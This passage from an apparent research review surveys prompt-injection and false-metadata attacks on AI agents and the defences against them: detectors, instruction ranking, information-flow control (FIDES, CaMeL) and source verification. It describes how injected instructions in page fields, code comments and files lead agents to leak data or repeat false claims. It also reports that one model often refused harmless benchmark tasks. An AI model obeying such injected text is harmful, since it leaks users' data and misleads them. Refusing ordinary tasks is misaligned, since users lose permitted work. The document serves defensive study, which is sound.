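These reports show that particular product versions failed when skilled researchers attacked them. They do not give the share of attempts that would have worked, and security companies have little reason to publish attacks that fail. Evidence of real victims is scarce. When Microsoft patched Reprompt, Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack. But such attacks can be hard to notice. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*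 (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the assistant's actions left a record that resembled ordinary research.

### Developers' tests of browser agents

Developers can run many attacks on their own products and measure how often they succeed. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports such tests of a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The tests included 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In a mode where Claude did not ask the user to approve most actions, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the extension's safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them.

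Anthropic also tested four kinds of browser-specific attack, including instructions in web addresses, tab titles and hidden form fields. New safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%.

This is unusually direct evidence about crafted addresses and titles in a real product, but its strength is hard to judge because Anthropic does not report the number of attempts or separate rates for the four kinds of attack. A rate of 35.7% would fit 5 successes in 14 attempts. If there were only 14 attempts, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Anthropic also designed some of the safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the result may not apply to new attacks.

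In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. Newer figures come from August 2026, in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. By then, no attack in the company's original test worked on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic therefore retired that test and adopted one with stronger attacks from professional testers. The figures count only attacks that the model actually encountered:

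| Model | Without additional safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The safeguards for Opus 4.5 were the best Anthropic had in November 2025. They consisted of probes that scan web content for injections and warn Claude when they find one, and they barely helped. The newer set combines improved probes with a classifier that blocks actions that don't match the user's request. With this set, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.3% of the time, all in cases Anthropic considered low-severity.

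Much of the improvement came from the model itself, since Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.5 without additional safeguards. A success rate also depends heavily on the attacks used, as Opus 5 had a perfect score on the original test but failed on some of the stronger attacks in the new test.

The 2026 figures do not separate attacks in addresses and tab titles from other injections, so the small 2025 set remains Anthropic's most specific result on these attacks. The tests also measured whether Claude followed malicious instructions, not how often it would accept a false title and repeat the claim in an answer. Prefilled prompts could also be a problem for the action classifier, which compares actions with the user's request. If an attacker's text arrives as the user's message, a harmful action may match that request.

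## Tests of defences: detectors, training and data tracking

A developer can filter out crafted text before a model reads it, teach the model to treat outside text with caution, or limit what the text can lead the model to do. Most tests of these defences use injected commands, because software can easily check whether an agent obeyed one. A defence that stops a command in a page's description may do nothing about a false publisher name in the same place, so test results for one may not apply to the other.

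### Judging each sentence in context

Whether an instruction is suspicious depends on where it appears. "Send the payment to this account" belongs in an invoice but not in a hotel review. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) therefore presents a detector, CAD, that evaluates each sentence together with the user's request and the rest of the document.

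CAD uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If E is the embedding of a text, CAD describes each sentence with two lists:

- E(sentence) represents the sentence by itself.
- E(request + document) − E(request + document without the sentence) represents what the sentence adds to everything around it.

A small classifier converts these numbers into a probability that the sentence is malicious. Software then deletes every sentence that scores above 0.5 and gives the agent the rest.

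Liu and colleagues compared CAD with ten other defences on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as paying bills and booking hotels, and on AgentDyn, which has longer and more complicated tasks. In the fixed attacks, the injected commands had the standard wording supplied with the benchmarks. In the adaptive attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each command over six rounds, using the results of earlier attempts against the same defence. The agent was GPT-4o-mini. These are the results for CAD, six of the other defences and an undefended agent:

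| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo: fixed attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: adaptive attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDyn: fixed attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| Spotlighting | 58.9% | 52.6% | 46.8% | 36.7% | 47.3% | 34.6% |
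| PromptGuard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| Progent | 62.0% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.5% | 6.1% | 18.3% | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on AgentDojo but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. CAD let through far fewer of the adaptive attacks. Progent and DRIFT, which restrict what the agent may do, were about as secure as CAD, but agents using them completed few of the AgentDyn tasks.

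Against an undefended agent, the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the standard wording, so six rounds of rewriting don't show the most that a determined attacker could achieve.

Even when nobody was attacking, CAD reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by about 8 percentage points on AgentDojo and 10 on AgentDyn, presumably because the detector deleted sentences the agent needed. The detector deletes more sentences when its threshold is lower. On AgentDyn, lowering the threshold to 0.25 reduced the adaptive attack success rate to about 7%, but the agent completed only 18% of the tasks. Raising it to 0.75 increased attack success to about 10%, but completed tasks also fell, to 23%. A more lenient filter should not make the agent less capable, so part of the variation in completed tasks is probably chance.

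Liu and colleagues could also make the detector stricter by training it on paraphrased attacks. They varied how much weight these had in training:

| Weight of paraphrased attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: adaptive attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
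| 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

With a weight of 5%, the detector stopped every adaptive attack on AgentDojo, and the agent still completed most of the tasks it could do before. The same setting made the agent nearly useless on AgentDyn, so developers have to choose the setting for each application. Extra training improved security in banking tasks with little loss of usefulness. In GitHub tasks, it improved security only slightly and blocked a lot of legitimate work.

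Context was important for the harder tasks. When Liu and colleagues removed the surrounding document from the detector's input, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 16.7%. Removing only the user's request reduced it to 28.3%.

The detector's main weakness against crafted metadata is that Liu and colleagues trained and tested it only on malicious instructions. A false date or publisher name fits naturally into a page and may add nothing unusual to the page's overall meaning. Even if CAD could recognise such a claim, it can only delete complete sentences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove an instruction woven into a useful sentence without losing the useful part.

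### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose one page in 10,000 is crafted, and a detector catches 95% of crafted pages but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. Among a million pages, 100 are crafted and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate pages. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, about 1%, are correct.

The general formula, where p is the share of pages that are crafted, is:

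share of alarms that are correct = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of crafted pages that the detector catches. The same detector gives very different results in different places:

| Crafted pages | Correct alarms per million pages | False alarms per million pages | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
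| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The detector could therefore work well on links that users have reported as suspicious and badly on ordinary web pages. Many security benchmarks contain far more attacks than an assistant would normally encounter, so the share of alarms that are correct in a benchmark is a poor estimate of the share in everyday use.

If one page in 10,000 is crafted, a detector's false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one honest page in 10,500, for half its alarms to be correct. Researchers would need a very large test to establish such a low rate. A detector that flags none of 250 honest pages could still have an actual false positive rate of about 1.2%.

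An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. In the example, it raises the probability that a page is crafted from 0.01% to 0.94%, which could justify a minor precaution such as an automatic second check. It would not justify asking the user to inspect the page every time, since about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

### Reassuring comments in malicious code

One of the few large tests of false evidence used computer code instead of web pages. In March 2026, researchers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found a script with thousands of lines of comments headed "Notice to AI". Comments are notes for human readers that a computer ignores when it runs the program. These comments described the script, in several languages, as legitimate and harmless. Cloudflare (2026) calls this prompt injection, but the published example contains only claims about the code, not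 commands.

The researchers inserted similar comments into 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them used for phishing. They asked seven unnamed models to classify the scripts, making 18,400 calls in all. The models detected 67.3% of the scripts without added comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 98.9% when comments made up more than half of it.

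Cloudflare concludes that a small proportion of comments works best for an attacker. However, the size of the files probably explains much of this pattern. Twenty comments are a tiny part of a large file but a considerable part of a small one, and the models missed most malicious code in large files even without added comments:

| Size of file | Number of scripts | Detected without added comments | Detected with 1 comment | Detected with 20 comments |
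|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Within each size group, adding 20 comments changed detection by at most about 7 points, and the largest change came from a group of only three scripts. Hiding malicious code in a large file was much more effective at evading detection than adding comments that presented the code as legitimate.

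Twenty comments clearly hurt one cheaper model, lowering its detection rate from 90% to 67%, though the averages don't show this. The same number raised another cheaper model's rate from 65% to 75%, and 1,000 comments raised it to 91%, presumably because so many reassuring comments looked suspicious. None of the three strongest models did worse with 20 comments. The test included no harmless scripts, so it cannot show whether many comments would also have made the models suspicious of harmless code.

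Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model examines the code. This works because comments don't affect what a program does. It is harder to apply to web pages, where a title or date may be what the reader needs. Cloudflare also suggests comparing claims in the text with what the code does, and this can be applied to web pages. For a page presented as a university's training site, that would mean checking whether it sends passwords to an unrelated domain.

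### Marking outside text and ranking instructions

Detectors leave the model itself unchanged. In 2024, researchers developed several ways to help a model separate the user's instructions from outside text:

- **Spotlighting** marks or encodes outside text so that its origin is more obvious. For example, software can replace every space in a fetched page with an unusual symbol and tell the model not to follow instructions in text that contains it.
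- **Instruction-ranking training** teaches the instruction hierarchy. It gives a model examples in which instructions from different roles conflict, and rewards it for following the one with more authority.
- **Separate encodings** add a signal for the source to each token's numbers before the model processes them. The word "send" then has a different representation in a user's message and in a web page.

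A separate encoding can be written as:

input for a token = numbers for the word + numbers for its source

Software supplies the second part, so an attacker can't change it by writing different text. But the model still has to learn what to do with the signal.

Spotlighting did poorly in a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, where it lowered the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo only from 59.6% to 52.6%. This fits the experiments on role confusion, in which writing style often had more effect than the role tag. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences.

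Newer models resist injected commands much better, though companies rarely publish enough detail to show which part of the training is responsible. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They ran 949 attacks on each model without any external defence:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
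|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

GPT-5.5 was the most secure model and also completed the most tasks, so resisting attacks need not make an agent less useful. Flash Lite's low attack success rate is weaker evidence of resistance, because it failed most ordinary tasks and may also have been unable to carry out the attacker's tasks. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised that the benchmark was testing prompt injection.

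GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable despite a score of zero on these attacks, because the attacks were fixed rather than adapted to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large-scale adaptive testing has succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model evaluated.

Results for a single model can also vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the document describing a new model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them.

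If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that some scenarios were consistently hard to attack while others were easy. A company that publishes only the single-attempt rate therefore leaves out much of what a persistent attacker could do.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Citing that card, the agency Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more resistant to injection than Sonnet 4.6.

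Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, introduced Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. The June rates therefore indicate how far resistance had improved by the middle of the year, but they don't measure the current model's resistance.

All these figures concern commands, so they do not measure resistance to false evidence. A model that ranks instructions perfectly will still read a page title as information about the page. InjectDefuser is one of the few defences in this group that researchers have tested on false evidence.

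### Attaching labels to data

Software can also record where each value came from and check that record before the agent acts. Lan and colleagues recommend this for everything that arrives from a web address, including titles and metadata. The technique, called information-flow control, is decades old in ordinary computing. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language models in a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

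FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Whenever the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label. If any source is untrusted, so is the result, and the permitted readers are those who could read all the sources:

readers(A and B together) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email, which includes confidential sales figures from Priya and a message from Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both, so software prevents the agent from sending it to Marco on its own. The software does not need to understand the sales figures or decide whether Marco has bad intentions.

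Once the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, reads an untrusted page, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted too. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted values in variables and shows the planner only their names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a separate, "quarantined" model to process the contents. That model has no tools, so an injected command cannot make it send an email. Its answer goes into another untrusted variable.

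CaMeL, another 2025 system, separates the two models more strictly. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that the planner writes a complete program from the user's request without seeing any untrusted data. Other software runs the program, tracks the origin of every value and checks the rules before each action. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends this design, explains that an injection can then change a variable's value but cannot give the planner instructions.

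### One link from fetch to refusal

This example uses the rules for sending messages that Costa and colleagues tested. A user asks an agent to read a page on pages.test and message Dora if there is anything she needs to do. An attacker has written in the page's description that Dora must confirm her account at `https://login.pages.test`.

1. The agent fetches the page. Software labels its title, description and text as untrusted.
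2. FIDES puts these fields into variables. The planner sees only a name such as `#fetch_0.description#`.
3. To find out whether Dora has to do anything, the planner opens the description. It can now read the link, and FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted.
4. The planner asks the messaging tool to send the link to Dora.
5. Before the tool runs, software checks the request. The rules allow a message if it contains no untrusted link and reveals nothing to unauthorised readers. They also allow one if the planner requested it while the conversation was still trusted. This request meets neither condition, so the software refuses it.

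The software does not check whether the link is malicious, and it would also block a genuine link from the same page. Rewording the text would not help the attacker, because the label depends on where the text came from.

If the user had asked the agent to forward the description, the planner could have passed the variable to the messaging tool without opening it. The conversation would still have been trusted, and these rules would have allowed the message, including the link. Costa and colleagues accept this because the user, rather than the page, decided that the agent should send the message. They also describe a stricter rule that requires both conditions, which would stop the link in either case but also block a larger number of harmless messages.

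### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested agents running GPT-4o on AgentDojo and counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 without checks before each action, and to none with them. The counts exclude cases that they examined by hand and did not consider real breaches, including three for FIDES with the checks.

The checks also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

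| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks (GPT-4o) | Ordinary agent with checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES with checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES with checks (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

Hiding data in variables let the agent complete many of the tasks that checks alone had blocked, except in travel. The stronger reasoning model, o1, made better use of the variables. But many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. A forged bill can contain the same instructions, so the rules blocked real and forged bills alike. A better model cannot solve this problem unless it has another way to tell who wrote the bill.

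More recent work on CaMeL found that its protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system built on GPT-5.2 to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, another wrote the summary, and a third sent it. CaMeL protected each of them separately. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address, and the first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted. But the second agent put the summary, which included the instruction, into its request to the third agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

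Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because the text loses its untrusted label as it passes from one agent to another. Their extension of CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. Attacks on their five models succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

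On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by about 1 point for the two strongest. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the defence reduced its completion rate with no measured gain in security. The benefit for such a model is protection against attacks that were not tested.

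Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about what data each tool may receive, and tested only the separation between planning and data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that without these rules, 138 of 141 injections in one category of tests succeeded against CaMeL with the model MiMo-v2.5. That rate is far higher than the 0.2% in Peters-Gill and colleagues' study, probably because the two studies tested different kinds of attack. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports near-perfect security for a newer system, RANDORI, which completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent.

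Even a fixed plan can give an attacker control if the user asks for too much flexibility. When a task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any command in the file. Without the rules on data, an attacker could then choose the agent's actions by putting commands in the file.

Tracking methods based on variables or repeated runs of the model also add substantial delays, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Later systems try to track data more precisely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted data through both the model and ordinary software, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether such data has influenced sensitive details of an action.

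Microsoft has added experimental support for this approach to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, though not yet for all the assistant's tools. It also includes FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

### A correct label on a false statement

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest news about a medicine. The agent finds a notice on a regulator's site and a page on pages.test with the false title "Official safety recall". An information-flow system labels both as public and untrusted because both came from the open web. If the quarantined model treats the false title as genuine, it writes that the regulator has recalled the medicine. This breaks none of the system's rules, because the agent sends no message and leaks no data.

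Costa and colleagues say they do not protect against attacks that only change the agent's text, such as one in the benchmark that gets an agent to recommend a particular place to visit. They point out that the text keeps its untrusted label, which an application could show to the user. But an accurate summary of the regulator's notice would have the same label. The application could refuse to use untrusted sources, but then it could not summarise most of the web.

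False evidence can also lead to an action, even when very little information reaches the planner. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "true" or "false", so the answer cannot contain a command. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to book a hotel in Paris if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers "true", and the agent makes the booking. If the rules accept such short answers, a hotel can get the booking by inflating its rating enough to change the answer from "false" to "true".

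Coarse labels can also cause problems. In one benchmark task, the user needed a link from an email, and FIDES failed to return the right one because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Microsoft describes a simple rule for GitHub that labels files from private repositories (collections of code with restricted access) as trusted. If an employee copies a false statement from a website into such a file, the rule labels that statement as trusted too.

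The published tests of FIDES and CaMeL do not measure how well a model judges false source labels, so neither has been shown to improve that judgement. The list of permitted domains that Lan and colleagues tested can stop a secret from leaving but not a false claim from entering a summary. The test of URLGuard used web addresses that contained false claims, but it included no harmless addresses for comparison. InjectDefuser came closest to addressing the problem because it checked the brand named on a page against something the attacker had not written, a list of that brand's real domains.

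## Existing ways to verify a source and what each certifies

InjectDefuser's list of brand domains is one of many ways to check a source against something its author does not control. Browsers, mail servers, cameras and software installers use others. Engineers designed most of them for people and ordinary programs, not for language models, and each establishes something quite narrow:

| Check | Who vouches | What for | What stays unverified |
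|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | A certificate authority | The site's operator controls the domain | The pages, and whatever a stranger adds to a link |
| Email authentication | The owner of the sending domain | The message had permission to use that domain | The sender's displayed name and the content |
| Content Credentials | Whoever signed the file | The file's stated history, and that nobody has changed the file since | Whether the stated history is true |
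| Signed request from an AI agent | The agent's operator | Whose agent is visiting | The website it visits |
| Signed link | The site that issued the link | The path and parameters are as issued | The fragment, and the motives of whoever shares the link |
| Content hash | Whoever recorded the hash | The file is the same as before | Whether it was honest to begin with |
| Software or tool registry | The registry | The package is the one its publisher registered | Whether the package does what its description claims |
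| Publisher rating | The rater | The publisher's past conduct | The article in front of the reader |

A model also needs to receive the result of verification in a form that page text cannot imitate. Anyone can type "verified" into a title, so ordinary software has to check the source and deliver the result separately from the page text.

### Web certificates

A site that uses `https` presents a certificate, which ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. Certificate authorities, organisations that browser makers trust, issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The SSL Store's *CAB Forum bans WHOIS, Legal Opinions for Domain Validation* describes one method, in which the applicant places a random value in the domain's public records. The browser later checks that the authority signed the certificate, that the domain name matches, and that the server holds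 the key.

Certificate authorities and browser makers set their rules through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* distinguishes domain-validated certificates from organisation-validated ones, which also name an organisation. A stricter type, extended validation, confirms the holder's legal identity. However, an early version of the guidelines, quoted by LevelBlue, states that such a certificate gives no assurance that the holder is honest or safe to do business with.

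The owner of `pages.test` can get a valid certificate for `news.example.org.pages.test`. The certificate covers only the host name, so it does not certify `?source=official` at the end of a link.

A valid certificate is also too common to be much evidence that a site is honest. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, serves more than 700 million websites. When it began ten years earlier, 39% of page loads used encryption, and in many parts of the world the figure is now above 95%. A fraudster can get a certificate as easily as an honest shop can, so the certificate's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

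Certificate authorities occasionally make serious mistakes. APNIC's *Ten years of Let’s Encrypt* (2026) describes how outsiders obtained DigiNotar certificates for other organisations' domains and could then intercept traffic to services such as Gmail. A domain's former owner can also still hold a working certificate for it after the domain changes hands. Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce how long this lasts. Let's Encrypt scheduled an optional 45-day certificate for May 2026, according to Webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt Changes Its Root Certificates on May 13* (2026).

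The software that fetches a page normally checks the certificate, but the model gets no record of the check except the `https` at the start of the address. Anybody can type `https` into a link they never expect the model to open.

### Email authentication

The "From" line of an email is easy to forge, and three standards together protect the domain in it. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message, and the receiver checks the signature with a key from the domain's public records. Neither is directly tied to the address the reader sees. DMARC, described in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), adds this link by passing a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in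 the "From" line. Strict mode requires identical domains, while relaxed mode also accepts `mail.example.org` for `example.org`.

A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain. Herr and Levine state that it implies no judgement of the message or the owner, and that DMARC does not cover lookalike domains or the name displayed beside the address. The phishing emails that fooled GPT-4o-mini in Litvak's test used the attacker's own domain in both the sender's address and the link, so they could pass DMARC. In the travel refund example, DMARC could stop an outsider from using the company's domain, but an email from an employee who lied about the department head's approval would pass.

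A failed check does not prove forgery either. Herr and Levine warn that some authorised messages fail, and they let the receiver decide how to handle messages that fail.

*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) announced the current version in May 2026, when DMARC joined the internet's formal standards track. The receiver now finds where an organisation's part of a domain name begins by looking for records at successive levels of the name, rather than relying on the published list of public suffixes.

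DMARC adoption is far from complete. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports a scan of leading web domains on 14 August 2026, in which 58.1% published a DMARC policy. Of those policies, 64.0% requested that receivers quarantine or reject messages that fail, so only about 37% of the domains requested any action against forgeries. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records on 52.1% of 1.8 million domains, up from 47.7% a year earlier, and enforcement on 22.9%.

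Counting messages instead of domains gives a much higher figure. DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* cites Cloudflare data in which 89% of messages passed in the first quarter of 2026. Large senders account for a lot of mail, and spam sent from the spammer's own domain can pass.

Mail servers usually record the result of a DMARC check in a technical header. An assistant that receives only the visible message doesn't see that header, and a sender can write "DMARC: pass" in the message text. A developer who wants the model to use the result has to take it from the receiving server's record and keep it separate from anything the sender wrote.

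### Content Credentials for pictures, sound and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*. A camera or editing program writes and signs a manifest that records how someone made and edited the file. If anyone later alters the manifest or the picture, validation fails. A validator also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. According to C2PA, these authorities may issue signing certificates only for products that have passed an evaluation.

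According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, an interim trust list from the early years has been frozen since 1 January 2026. Software may still accept signatures under the old list but must distinguish them from those under the new list.

Young and colleagues stress that valid provenance does not prove content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A photographer can sign a genuine picture of last year's flood and publish it as this week's. Young and colleagues also consider signatures from ordinary offline cameras too weak for high-confidence results, because owners can tamper with their devices, and they recommend storing the signing keys in protected hardware. Version 2.3 of the specification introduced certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is.

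Older picture metadata, such as the Exif fields that give a camera model and date, usually has no signature, and anyone can edit it. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to detect and display provenance data. Young and colleagues point out that the law covers any data that follows a widely adopted standard, which might include manipulated Exif fields. If so, a platform would show readers a crafted date in its own official-looking display.

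Valid credentials can mislead too. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. For instance, someone could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photo so that an accurate record of AI editing discredits the whole picture. The researchers recommend showing where in the picture the edits are.

Content Credentials currently do little for web page metadata. Young and colleagues explain that the credentials work for text only in file types that can hold a manifest, such as PDFs and Office documents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes extending them to pages written for AI agents. Publishers would sign each page's text together with references to its sources and a declaration of how much human supervision it had. A content farm could still falsely declare supervision, but the declaration would carry the farm's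 signature, and the authorities could revoke the farm's key, which would remove trust from everything it had published.

### Signed requests from AI agents

Conversely, websites need to verify whose agent is visiting them. Any program can claim to be a well-known company's crawler, since the name it gives is only a line of text in the request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes how agents can sign their requests. Each request includes the location of the operator's public keys, which the website uses to check the signature.

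Companies have adopted request signing before the standard is finished. Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and Vercel check the signatures.

This protects websites from impostors but gives the agent no information about the website. It could even make deception easier, since a dishonest site that reliably recognises an agent can show it a different page from the one people see. An operator's signature also doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that credentials, permissions and provenance each cover a particular moment, and none of them establishes whether an agent keeps behaving consistently with its identity between those moments.

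Signatures on a model's answers have similar limits. *AEX* (2026), a design for signing the output of AI services, can prove that a trusted provider signed a particular answer to a particular request. The paper states that this does not prove the answer is factually true.

### A signed link, step by step

A site can stop strangers from changing the parameters of its links. Suppose example.org's server keeps a secret key, K, and issues this address:

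`https://example.org/report?expires=2027-01-01&lang=fr&code=9f2c…`

It computes the code from everything between the host and the code itself:

code = HMAC(K, "/report?expires=2027-01-01&lang=fr")

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a text to give a number of fixed length. Changing a single character of the text changes the result unpredictably, and nobody without the key can work out the new one. When someone opens the link:

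1. The server sets the code aside and puts the remaining parameters in a fixed order.
2. It computes the code again with its own key.
3. It compares the two codes. If they differ, or the expiry date has passed, it returns an error.
4. If they match, it returns the report.

If a stranger adds `&status=retracted` to the link, the text used to calculate the code changes, so the link no longer opens. A random guess at a 128-bit code has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. But the server must include every parameter in the calculation, because if it includes only the ones it recognises, the link will still open with the false claim in it.

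Even when the server does everything correctly, the code cannot protect the fragment, which never reaches the server, so an attack such as HashJack would still work. A model may also read `status=retracted` in a link without opening it. The model can't check the code because it doesn't have the key, and an invented code looks much like a real one. A digital signature would partly solve this, because it uses a private key for signing and a public one for checking. Software at the assistant's end could verify the link before the model read it.

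Some links open an assistant with a prompt already written, like the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft investigated. The company that runs the assistant could accept only prompts that carry its own code. A shop could no longer write a link that asks the assistant to remember the shop as a trusted source, or add that request to somebody else's signed link, but harmless buttons on other websites would also stop working.

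If the company wanted to keep those buttons, it could issue codes to anyone who asked. But then the shop would ask for one, and the code would correctly certify that the shop's prompt had arrived unaltered. The company could avoid this by including the user's account in the calculation:

code = HMAC(K, account + prompt)

Such a link works only for the account it was made for. An attacker who creates one and sends it to a victim gains nothing, but colleagues can't share prompts this way either. In any of these versions, the code cannot establish that the person who clicked agrees with the words.

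### Requests forged from another site

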